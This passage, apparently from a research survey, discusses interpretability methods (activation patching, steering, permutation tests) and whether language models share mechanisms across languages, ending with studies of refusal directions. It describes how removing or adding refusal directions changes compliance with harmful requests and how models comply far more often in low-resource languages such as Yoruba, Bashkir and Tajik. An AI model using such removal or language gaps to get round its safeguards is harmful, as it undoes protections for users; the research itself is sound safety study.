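Other null results are uninformative because the experiment could not have shown an effect. Qian and Scherrer report that patching the source sentence changed nothing when both prompts translated the same sentence from the same language. If the prompts were identical up to the end of that sentence, the states were identical too, and the patch replaced each state with itself. It's worth checking that the donor and recipient states differ before interpreting a null result.

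A test can also use the wrong layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared refusal directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. Across all layers, the two were most similar around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to English around layers 20 to 25. So the weak effect of the Bashkir direction may partly reflect the choice of layer. Ivanova did not test whether refusal also transfers at these better-aligned layers. The comparison also covered five token positions at every layer, and the highest of that many similarities will be above the typical value even if the directions have no real alignment.

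### The best of many layers

The same thing happens with patching. If we test 32 layers, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Picking the layer with the largest effect also exaggerates the size of the effect, because that layer's lead is partly due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about layer-by-layer comparisons of models, where the best match is inflated even when the models' representations are unrelated.

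The simplest remedy is to choose the layers on some prompts and measure the effect on others. In the Thai example, we could use 100 requests to choose the band and the other 100 to estimate its effect. Halving the number of requests would widen the interval for matched minus random from 38–54 points to roughly 35–57, which matters little here. All the translations and rewordings of a request have to stay in the same half.

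*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* repeated this kind of split 200 times for each model. In each split, it used some of the items to choose the layer, the site within the layer and the combination of positions. On the remaining items, it measured how much better three positions did than the best two. The advantage averaged between 0.11 and 0.39, depending on the model, and was positive in 83% to 100% of the splits. But for the two instruction-tuned models, the 95% intervals included zero. One of these, Gemma 2 2B, had only 14 usable items, and its advantage fell from 0.36 on all items to 0.19 on held-out ones. Because the 200 splits reshuffle the same few items, their results are not independent.

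When there are too few prompts to split, a maximum-statistic permutation test can correct for the search. For the Thai example it would work like this:

1. For request $i$ and layer $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be 1 if only the matched patch causes refusal, −1 if only the random one does, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each layer, compute a test statistic $T_j$, such as the average of $d_{ij}$ divided by its standard error. Record the largest, $M = \max_j T_j$.
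3. For each request, flip a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of $d_{ij}$ at every layer. Recompute all the statistics and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of maxima at least as large as the original $M$.

If the matched and random patches were equivalent, swapping their labels would make no difference, so the coin flips show how large the best result among 32 layers tends to be by chance. Using the same flip at every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which makes the test less strict than treating the layers as independent.

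In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applied a test of this kind to patches in Mistral-7B as it answered survey questions as a member of a given demographic group. Each patch replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer, at the token naming the group, with outputs from a run about another group. Robbani tested all 32 layers for six types of group, using 12 pairs of groups per type and 20 questions per pair, which gave 240 results for each type.

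For groups defined by race and political ideology, layer 11 had the largest effect. Treating the 240 results as independent gave p = 0.0005, even after correcting for the search. But the 20 questions in each pair involve the same two groups, so their results tend to be correlated. When Robbani flipped signs for whole pairs, the p-value rose to 0.066. Four of the six types had passed the first version of the test, but none passed the second.

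Robbani had singled out layer 11 in an earlier analysis without patching. Testing that layer alone, with the same data and the same test statistic of 3.22, gave p = 0.0020. This is a good reason to choose a band from similarity measurements before patching. The clustering also matters for refusal. If our 200 harmful requests were ten rewordings each of 20 basic requests, we should flip signs by group.

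### Layers outside the band

The result for layers 14 to 18 doesn't show that these layers are special, because any layer from 5 onwards might have given 70%. We also need to test the early and late comparison bands with the same donors and controls.

Patching the late band will probably work too, but if patching layer 30 raises refusal to 93%, we may only have copied the first word of an English refusal. A patch at the last token therefore shows where a signal becomes available more reliably than where it stops mattering. Reading the finished answers helps, because a refusal written in Thai is better evidence that the model used a shared signal than an English apology is.

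*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) deals with an extreme case of this problem. Its models represent a caption as a single vector taken from one token position. Patching the state at that position at the end of the network amounts to replacing the output, so the patch is certain to work. The controls therefore include patching a different position, and using random English captions as donors four layers before the end.

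Patching several layers together can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is. When Zhang and Nanda patched together the feed-forward components of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They suggest that the layers may do something together that none can do alone, or that a joint patch blocks the recipient's information from passing between them. They recommend patching single layers first.

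### When there is too little room to move

Recovery becomes unstable when the donor and recipient behave almost alike. If the model had refused 90% of the Thai requests, the gap to English would be 5 points, or ten requests. One extra refusal would then change recovery by 0.1.

Ivanova's results show how a ceiling can also create the appearance of success. After removal of the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik. This looks like a powerful intervention until we learn that compliance was 92% to begin with. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change in compliance by the room that was left:

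$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

For Tajik this is zero. The correction removes the false impression, but it magnifies noise when compliance has little room to change. Removing the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowered compliance from 88% to 72%, a $\Delta$ of −1.30. Removing the Belarusian direction in Bashkir gave a $\Delta$ of 0.13, but Ivanova's interval for the compliance rate after removal corresponds to a $\Delta$ between about −0.08 and 0.35.

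Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any of the languages tested. That seems too strong for Tajik. Compliance in Belarusian started at 25%, which left plenty of room for an increase, and removing the Tajik direction raised it to 72%. By the same formula, $\Delta$ is 0.63. Ivanova doesn't report the effect of removing a random direction, so we can't say how much of the increase came from disturbing the model in general.

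Where possible, it is better to choose an intervention that shifts the behaviour the way it has more room to change. If a model complies with 92% of requests, an intervention can lower compliance much more than it can raise it. Adding the English direction in Tajik reduced compliance to 43%.

Counting refusals can distort comparisons even when refusal rates are far from the ceiling. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. The same patch could therefore appear to have a large effect in Thai and none in Swahili only because the Thai requests were already close to being refused. A continuous measure, such as the score of a typical first word of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, would show shifts too small to change the refusal count.

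### States the model would not reach by itself

After a cross-language patch, the last token has an English state while all the earlier positions have Thai ones. No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so later layers may respond to it in ways that are poor evidence of how the model handles normal Thai requests.

Zhang and Nanda looked for such side effects inside GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", certain attention heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. On normal prompts, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with random noise, the heads' attention was split almost evenly between the two names. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the normal score difference completely when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence (1.04), but only about half of it when the prompt contained noise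 (0.49). The noise had damaged the copying mechanism as well as removing the name.

Answers that are garbled, repetitive or switch between languages can also be signs of damage. They should have their own category, because a classifier forced to choose between refusal and compliance may count them as refusals. A score difference alone can also make damage look like a shift towards refusal. In most of our unpatched Thai runs, the model strongly favours complying. Damage that makes its predictions more uniform will lower the score for complying and so narrow the gap, even if the patch does nothing to promote refusal specifically.

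*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* found damage of this kind by scoring the right and wrong answers separately. States from other items lowered the wrong answer's score by 5 to 14 units, at least as much as states from the right item, which lowered it by 3 to 11. But states from other items also lowered the right answer's score by 8 to 17 units, while states from the right item left it nearly unchanged in most models.

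For the Thai example, a useful comparison would be a donor from one of the 40 Thai requests that the model refuses without intervention, because the model does reach that donor's state in Thai. If this donor makes the model give ordinary Thai refusals to other Thai requests, while the English donor causes refusals along with a lot of broken text, part of the English donor's effect probably comes from combining states that don't normally occur together.

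## What the tests show for comprehension, facts, grammar and reasoning

Published studies of ordinary behaviours vary in how many of these checks they include. Some show that the middle layers encode something in the same form in several languages, some show that the model uses it, and a few show both.

### Reading comprehension

Llama 3.1 8B answers 80% of Belebele's reading-comprehension questions correctly in English, but 69% in Italian and 55% in Thai. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the extra errors occur because the model's middle layers represent those questions too differently from their English versions.

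They first needed a measure of alignment for single questions. Suppose a French question gives the premise "Je suis un chat" (I am a cat) and the possible endings "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!" (woof). The question counts as aligned at a layer if the premise with each ending is more similar to its own translation than to the translation with the other ending. A question can easily pass by luck because there are so few comparisons, so a stricter version also requires translations to be more similar to each other than the premise with one ending is to the premise with the other in the same language. For Hindi story questions at layer 14, 92.9% passed the lenient test but only 64.9% passed the strict one.

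The study covers 24 languages besides English, in three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, there were 33 combinations of language, benchmark and alignment measure. In 30 of them, questions the model got right in both languages were aligned more often than questions it got right only in English. But only eight of the differences were statistically significant, and the three measures reuse the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that alignment causes the model to answer correctly in both languages.

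Ravisankar and colleagues then tested patching, only in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 148 Belebele questions that the model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian, and copied the English state into the Italian run at one of the last two tokens. Patching layer 14 at the second-to-last token corrected about 102 of the errors (68.9%).

Ravisankar and colleagues used a same-answer control to find out how many of these patches might have transferred only the answer letter. In one example, the model gets a French question about the noise a dog makes wrong, and the correct answer is B. Patching from the English version of the question corrects the error, but so does patching from an English question about who painted "The Persistence of Memory", where the answer is also B. The first patch may therefore have supplied only the letter B, so the test is inconclusive for this question.

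At layer 14, 41.2% of the Italian errors (61 questions) were corrected only by the matched donor. The other 41 corrected questions were inconclusive in the same way as the dog question. The control therefore removes about 40% of the apparent successes but leaves a substantial effect.

In later layers, the correction rate at the last token keeps rising and reaches nearly 100% at the end of the network, where the patch inserts the English answer. At the second-to-last token, the rate falls steeply after about layer 25, presumably because the relevant information has already moved to the last token. Patching the second-to-last token can therefore help to show where a band ends, which is difficult to see from the last token.

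The experiment supports all three claims for part of the Italian errors: the middle layers encode something about the question, its form works in both languages, and the model can use it to answer. Ravisankar and colleagues conclude more broadly that misalignment with English is the main cause of errors in other languages. But the donor was always a run in which the model answered correctly. A reworded Italian question that the model gets right might have worked just as well, in which case the problem would have little to do with English. The researchers also did not copy Italian states into English runs, which would have tested whether Italian questions normally produce the shared form.

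### Multiple-choice reasoning and model size

A result from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for larger ones. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) compared three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used Belebele and two other sets of multiple-choice questions, mMMLU (general knowledge and problem solving) and mHellaSwag (common sense). They used the logit lens to measure whether the middle layers gave more probability to the answers in the prompt's language or to their English translations.

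The smallest models favoured English in the middle layers. The largest favoured the prompt's language more, and in Gemma 2 27B that language overtook English from layer 22. Lim and colleagues interpret this as a move from a shared space into separate subspaces for each language, which they think larger models have the capacity to maintain.

They then asked whether this makes a model's answers less consistent. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the correlation between the model's rankings of the answer options. If separate processing is harmful, languages that lean further from English should be less consistent with the others, giving a negative correlation. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

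| Benchmark | 3B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belebele | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| mMMLU | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The relationship disappears on Belebele in the largest model, which fits the paper's conclusion that separate processing affects larger models less. It stays just as strong on mHellaSwag, though that benchmark covers only ten languages. The correlations can't show what causes the inconsistency, because the amount of training data in a language could affect both measurements.

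To test for a causal effect, Lim and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations for English questions and for their translations, then added it at the last token as a steering vector. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards English made the answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones, while steering away made them worse. The effect was smaller in the larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B greater consistency sometimes came with lower accuracy.

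There was no random-vector control, so steering away from English might have done harm simply by disturbing the model. Disturbance is less likely to explain the improvement, because accuracy was measured on all the questions, not just those the model got wrong. The smaller models can probably use an English-like state when answering in other languages. But the evidence that larger models process languages separately comes mainly from the logit lens, and a state that decodes to Thai words could still have a form that other languages share. Bogdanov and Huang swapped mathematical features between languages and got similarly mixed results across models.

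### Recalling a fact

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro and colleagues (2024) studied how XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 process prompts such as "The capital of France is". XGLM and EuroLLM are built like the models described so far, while mT5 has separate networks for reading the prompt and writing the answer.

The patching experiments suggest that recall happens in stages. The last token's state first encodes the relation, such as "capital of", and then the output language. The model applies the two together, like a function, to the subject, such as France, to get the answer.

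An invented example shows what this predicts. Suppose the Thai recipient prompt asks for the capital of Japan and the English donor prompt asks for the currency of South Korea. If we copy the state at the last token, the answer should depend on how far the donor run has got:

| What the donor state contains | Expected answer |
| --- | --- |
| The relation | เยน (yen, in Thai) |
| The relation and the output language | yen |
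| The finished answer | won |

In the first two rows, the model still takes the subject from the recipient's prompt, so it gives the currency of Japan.

This order is compatible with the one in word translation, even though it seems to be the reverse. In translation, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. Here the relation comes before the language, but the answer still comes after it. A translation prompt also has a relation, "is a translation of", but it is the same in the donor and the recipient, so patching can't show when the model encodes it.

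If the model encodes the relation before the output language, the relation could well have the same form in every language. The order doesn't prove this, because the model could encode "capital of" differently for Thai and English prompts and still add the output language afterwards. A better test is to insert an English relation state into the Thai run and check whether the model outputs "เยน" ("yen").

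### Removing knowledge in languages not edited

Another test for sharing is to damage knowledge in some languages and see whether the model loses it in others. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, did this with school chemistry. They retrained one layer of Llama 3.1 8B on questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The training pushed the layer's states for chemistry questions towards a fixed random vector, while keeping its states for history and law questions close to their original values.

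They then tested German, French, Hindi and Italian, which they had not used in the retraining. These are the average accuracies over those four languages:

| Layer retrained | Chemistry | History and law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.5% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% |

Li and colleagues had used similarity measurements to choose layers 8 to 23. Editing layer 9 or layer 16, both in that range, removed the model's knowledge of chemistry in all four languages but left most of its knowledge of history and law.

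Editing layer 2 reduced accuracy on history and law from 84% to 63% in English, but from 58% to 1% in German. The retraining used examples in three languages to protect these subjects, but at layer 2 that protection did not extend to German. At layer 9 it mostly did, as we would expect if the languages' representations had converged by then. The layer 30 result can't show whether representations are shared, because editing that layer failed to remove chemistry even in English.

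It is less clear that the edit removed individual facts. The questions come from a benchmark with four answer options, so if the test kept that format, a model that had lost only its knowledge of chemistry could still get about 25% by guessing. Scores near zero suggest that the edited model often failed to give a usable answer. For this failure to carry over to German, the model only has to represent the topic of chemistry in the same form in German and English. It could still store the facts separately for each language.

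Training before the edit may also have encouraged shared representations. Li and colleagues first trained the model on the material in every supported language, which raised its chemistry score from 12% to 86% in English and from 5% to 68% in German. Most of the knowledge they later removed was therefore newly learned from parallel versions of the same material.

The results were weaker in other models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, chemistry accuracy was 15.8% after editing the chosen layer, compared with 33.7% after editing a late layer. In Bloom, editing the chosen layer preserved history and law knowledge barely better than editing an early layer (6.4% against 6.0%), but the scores were too low to conclude much from.

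The choice of layer also mattered less with a different retraining method. Applied to an early layer of Llama, the method removed chemistry knowledge while keeping accuracy on history and law at 55.3%, averaged over all seven languages, close to the 58.6% at layer 9. The evidence that edits carry over between languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that they must be made in the middle layers.

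### Negation and other grammar

Languages express negation differently. English puts "not" after "is", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders and found that dissimilar languages share features for grammatical concepts. But Brinkmann and colleagues found only weak sharing for negation, and they did not test whether the features affected the output.

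Nguyen and colleagues did test this in six chat models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price", in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they used 150 pairs to compute a negation direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal states for the negative and positive sentences, and tested it on 100 other pairs. While the model translated a sentence, they added a multiple of the direction to its states at every token of that sentence, in a single layer. If the direction encodes negation, adding it should make the translation of a positive sentence negative, and subtracting it should make the translation of a negative sentence positive.

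A direction from one language usually worked in the others. Averaged over language pairs, adding and removing negation each succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. In the three models tested, the English direction also worked at least 85% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose it.

Random directions of the same length added negation in 0% of cases (the median of five attempts) and removed it in at most 8%. The difference makes sense because a disturbance can make a model miss the word "not" but is unlikely to make it insert one in the right place, so adding negation is the more convincing test. The criteria were also strict, since the translation had to be in the right language and keep the rest of the sentence's content.

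The result goes beyond copying a particular word. In 44 cases, the models translated a Chinese negative with an English word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

Cosine similarity alone would have overstated how closely the negation directions from different languages matched. In Gemma 3 4B, their average similarity was 0.96, but it fell to 0.64 without a single very large dimension. Removing that dimension made almost no difference to the interventions, so it had little to do with negation.

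Two languages can share a representation well enough for a direction to transfer one way but much less reliably the other way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences, while the English direction worked at least 77% of the time in every language.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a single sparse-autoencoder feature in each of three models that could control negation in all four languages, though less reliably for Vietnamese in Llama. This seems to contradict the weak sharing that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but that study used different models and did not intervene on the features. Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the features that worked best, so these may not be typical. They cite another study, which found that most features active in several languages do not have the same effect in each.

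The experiment supports the claims that negation has a common form across languages and that later layers can use it. It is weaker evidence about whether they normally do, because the interventions were two to six times as large as the natural difference between positive and negative sentences. The experiment tested only translation, mostly into English. Other grammar may be shared less. For example, the components for verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar grammar.

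### Choosing the output language

Multilingual models can use the same components across languages even when choosing which language to write in. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in this choice in Gaperon, a family of models trained largely on English and French. Most of the paper concerns phrases planted during training that make the models switch language, but one experiment used ordinary text without them.

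Lasnier and colleagues used an English passage as the recipient prompt and measured the log probability of the first token of the passage's continuation in another language, such as German. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on German passages. This average doesn't carry the content of any particular passage, so if the replacement raised the log probability, the head was probably carrying a signal to write German. They did the same for French, Italian and Spanish, and listed the ten most effective heads for each language.

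In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two languages shared between five and eight of their top ten heads. This gives an overlap (heads on both lists divided by heads on either) of 0.33 to 0.67. If the heads were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be below 0.01.

Random choice from the whole network is an easy baseline to beat, because the most effective heads may be concentrated in a few late layers. The heads the paper singles out are in layers 27 and 30. But even if only 160 heads could plausibly matter, two random lists of ten would share 0.6 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.03, which is still far below the observed overlap.

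This is evidence that the model uses the same components across languages, but it doesn't show that the signals have the same form, as a shared representation would require. A head that makes the model write German after German text and French after French text must send different signals in the two cases. The experiment also covers only four European languages that use the same alphabet, so it doesn't show whether the model would use these heads for Thai.

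### How sharing develops during training

Körner and colleagues ran their word-translation patches on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training to test whether its languages started out separate and later merged, which a finished model doesn't show. As a control, they used donor prompts where the task was to copy an English word, which the model learned to do very early.

The English donors and the averages over other languages improved at about the same time during training. If the model had first built an English space and only later connected other languages to it, the English donors should have improved much earlier. They had a small early advantage for answers in English, but none at any stage for answers in Chinese or Russian. For most language pairs, patching matched ordinary translation early in training, so the shared form seems to develop along with the ability to translate.

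Some languages connected to it better than others. Patching improved English output more than Chinese, and Chinese more than Russian, roughly in line with their shares of the training data. Results for input in Swahili, which was absent from the training data, varied much more from one saved version to the next.

Translation in the languages with less data improved in the last tenth of training. Until then, the parallel texts had mostly paired English with one other language. For this last phase, the developers switched to parallel texts that also connected other languages to each other. Körner and colleagues suggest that this helped align the languages. The same phase also contained much more high-quality text, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the parallel data.

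### Why one behaviour can't stand in for another

The controls differ as much as the results do:

| Behaviour | Evidence of sharing | Strength of the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word translation | Strong, even with states averaged over many languages | Strong: the patch must produce a particular new word |
| Negation in translation | Strong in eight languages, but sometimes better in one direction | Fairly strong: random directions almost never work |
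| Reading comprehension | Partial: 41% of the Italian errors needed the matched donor | Fairly strong: unrelated question with the same answer |
| Mathematical features | Varies between models | Fairly strong: values from other problems, and permuted values |
| Chemistry knowledge | Strong in Llama 3.1, weaker in Qwen 2.5, unclear in Bloom | Moderate: other layers and other subjects |
| Choice of output language | Many of the same heads, but no evidence of the same form | Moderate: overlap expected by chance |
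| Recall of facts | Suggestive: the relation comes before the output language | Limited: the order of the steps doesn't test for a common form |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Apparently less in larger models | Weak: no random vector |

Different behaviours can use shared states in different places within one model. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature that controls negation is in layer 4 and acts on the words of the sentence, while the content of a translation does not become available at the last token until layer 17. A researcher who chose a band of layers based on one of these results could easily find no effect when testing the other behaviour there.

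Sharing can also differ between behaviours that pass through the same layer and position, so a claim that a model uses a shared state applies only to a particular output. Suppose the first number in a state represents the topic of a request in both English and Thai, and the second represents whether the request is harmful, but only in English. Patching the first number would change the topic in both languages. But if refusal depends on the second number, the model would answer a harmful Thai request even though it represented the topic correctly.

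How a behaviour is trained may also affect how much of it is shared across languages. Training on translation rewards a model for connecting languages, but refusal training may not reward it for connecting refusals. Refusal could still build on concepts that the model already represents in a shared form. Strong sharing in word translation makes this plausible, but doesn't show whether refusal depends on those concepts in every language.

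## Whether refusal uses the same mechanism in every language

The main studies of refusal across languages average a model's states over many requests to get a single refusal vector for each language, rather than copying whole states between runs. They then test whether the vectors match and whether one language's vector works in another. More recent studies look for the individual components that refusal depends on and check how many of them two languages share.

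### Extracting a refusal direction

The starting point is a set $A$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, all in the same language. The refusal direction at layer $j$ and token position $i$ is the difference between the model's average states on the two sets:

$$r_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h_i^{(j)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_i^{(j)}(x)$$

This method is called difference in means. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each request, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common, including their language. This leaves the systematic differences between the sets, which may include differences other than harmfulness.

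In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language. They read the states at the tokens that the chat template adds after the request. These tokens are the same in every language, so positions didn't have to be matched across languages. The researchers computed a candidate direction at each layer and token position, then kept the one that most influenced refusal on separate validation prompts.

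Before averaging, they discarded harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, based on the probability that its reply would begin with a typical refusal word. The direction therefore mixes a signal that the request is harmful with the decision to refuse it, although *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the directions for these two can be almost perpendicular.

We can test for sharing with the additive patch, which adds a multiple of the English direction to the states at every token position in one layer of another language's run. If the model would normally answer a harmful Korean request but refuses it after the addition, its later layers can use the English form of the signal in a Korean run. As with the English donors in the Thai example, this doesn't show whether Korean requests produce that form on their own.

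This test needs harmless requests as well as the random-vector control, because a vector that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly on harmful ones.

### Near-parallel directions in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) built a dataset called PolyRefuse. They took harmful English prompts from three public safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and translated them into 13 other languages with Google Translate. This gave them 572 harmful test prompts in each language. They then machine-translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard, an open moderation classifier, to classify each one as a refusal or not.

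Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5 7B (74.0%) and Gemma 2 9B (56.6%) also complied most often in Yoruba. The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps, because Llama complied far more often in Korean and Japanese than in Thai (10.0%), which has less text available.

Despite these differences, the refusal directions from different languages were approximately parallel. In Llama, their similarity peaked around layer 12, close to where the most effective directions were found. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Yoruba was the exception, with compliance falling only from about 58% to 28%.

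The results of adding the directions are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the fact that the directions are parallel. The prompts in every language are translations of the same two sets, which differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Those differences would survive translation, so the directions could look alike even if each language had its own way of triggering refusal. Adding a direction that captured only a difference in topic would be much less likely to make a model refuse in 14 languages.

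However, the main text reports no random-vector control for these additions and gives refusal results only for harmful prompts, so we can't tell how selective the added direction was.

### How parallel directions can give unequal refusal

A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse far less often in one of them. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths, so a language's refusal vector can have a cosine similarity of 1 with the English one even if harmful requests in that language move the model's state only slightly along the refusal direction.

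As an invented example, suppose the model refuses a request when the model's state is more than 5 units along the refusal direction. Harmless requests average 0 in every language, and positions for each kind of request are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. I chose the averages for harmful requests to roughly match the compliance rates of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Requests | Average position | Refusal rate | Refusal rate after adding 4 units |
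| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, English | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful, Korean | 6 | 69% | 99% |
| Harmful, Yoruba | 3 | 16% | 84% |
| Harmless, any language | 0 | 1% | 31% |

The three refusal directions are exactly parallel, with lengths of 10, 6 and 3. Adding 4 units along the shared direction brings Korean up to the level of English but also makes the model refuse nearly a third of harmless requests. The addition moves every request by the same amount, so it can't make harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart.

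Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages. The harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two clusters. When the researchers shifted these prompts' states towards those of the refused prompts, by the average difference between the two groups, the model refused nearly all of them.

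They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be the average distance to prompts of the same kind and $b$ the average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. These are the scores for the five languages they compared, alongside the compliance rates:

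| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Gemma complies more often in languages with worse separation, as the explanation predicts. In Llama, however, Yoruba has a better separation score than German but a compliance rate more than 20 times as high. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts forming a compact cluster, which raises the score even if the cluster lies close to the harmless one.

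The clusters may also be well separated but in the wrong place. In the invented example, suppose harmless Yoruba requests average −7 instead of 0, while harmful ones stay at 3. The gap would be 10 units, as wide as in English, but the model would still refuse only 16% of the harmful requests. The silhouette score also reflects separation in directions unrelated to refusal, such as topic.

The difference matters for fixing the problem. If the harmless requests start at −7, adding 4 units raises the refusal rate on harmful requests to 84% and leaves the rate on harmless ones almost unchanged. So when we add a direction, the refusal rate on harmless requests can help distinguish a misplaced signal from a weak one.

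### Languages with less training data

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that was clearly low-resource, as Ivanova points out. Polish and Thai, which Wang and colleagues also mention as having fewer resources, have many more tools and datasets. Ivanova therefore extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These are the compliance rates before and after adding the English direction:

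| Language | Before | After | Share of compliance removed | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.065 |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but removed only about half of it in Bashkir and Tajik. The share removed is the fall in compliance divided by the starting rate, so for Bashkir it is (0.88 − 0.41)/0.88. Compliance had room to fall in all three languages, so ceiling effects are not a concern. The corresponding share for Yoruba in Gemma was also about half.

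Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal directions is "graded rather than binary", which fits the geometry. Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and separation was 0.356 in English but much worse in Bashkir and Tajik. The Yoruba direction also diverged from the English one in this model, but not in the models that Wang and colleagues analysed.

The response to one added vector varies by degree across languages, but this may not reflect how much of the mechanism they share. In the invented example, all the languages use exactly the same form, but the same addition reduces compliance from 31% to 1% in Korean and from 84% to 16% in Yoruba. Languages that start further from the threshold need a larger addition. Testing several strengths in each language, on harmless requests as well, would show whether Bashkir needs more of the English signal or can't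 use it fully.

The weak geometric match may also be partly due to noise. If the extraction discards harmful requests that the model is unlikely to refuse, few may be left to average in a language where the model complies 92% of the time.

The study covers one model, and all its prompts were machine-translated. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers of the three languages, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. A badly translated request may no longer look harmful, so poor translation could produce both the high compliance and the poor separation, even if the model handled well-written Bashkir requests much better.

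Native speakers did correct the translations for Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues also had them rewrite the harmful prompts to suit local culture. They then measured how much of the English direction $r_E$ appears in each language's own harmful-minus-harmless vector $r_L$:

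$$\frac{r_E \cdot r_L}{r_E \cdot r_E} = \cos(r_E, r_L) \, \frac{\|r_L\|}{\|r_E\|}$$

This measure depends on length as well as direction, as the right-hand side shows, so it would reveal a weak signal that cosine similarity misses. At layer 16 of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, it was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama. There the cosine was 0.46 and the measure was 27%, so the Swahili vector was about 59% as long as the English one. In the other cases the cosine was between about −0.15 and 0.14, so the directions were far from parallel.

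The literal and localised versions gave very similar vectors within each language, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95, so the cultural rewriting explains little of the mismatch with English.

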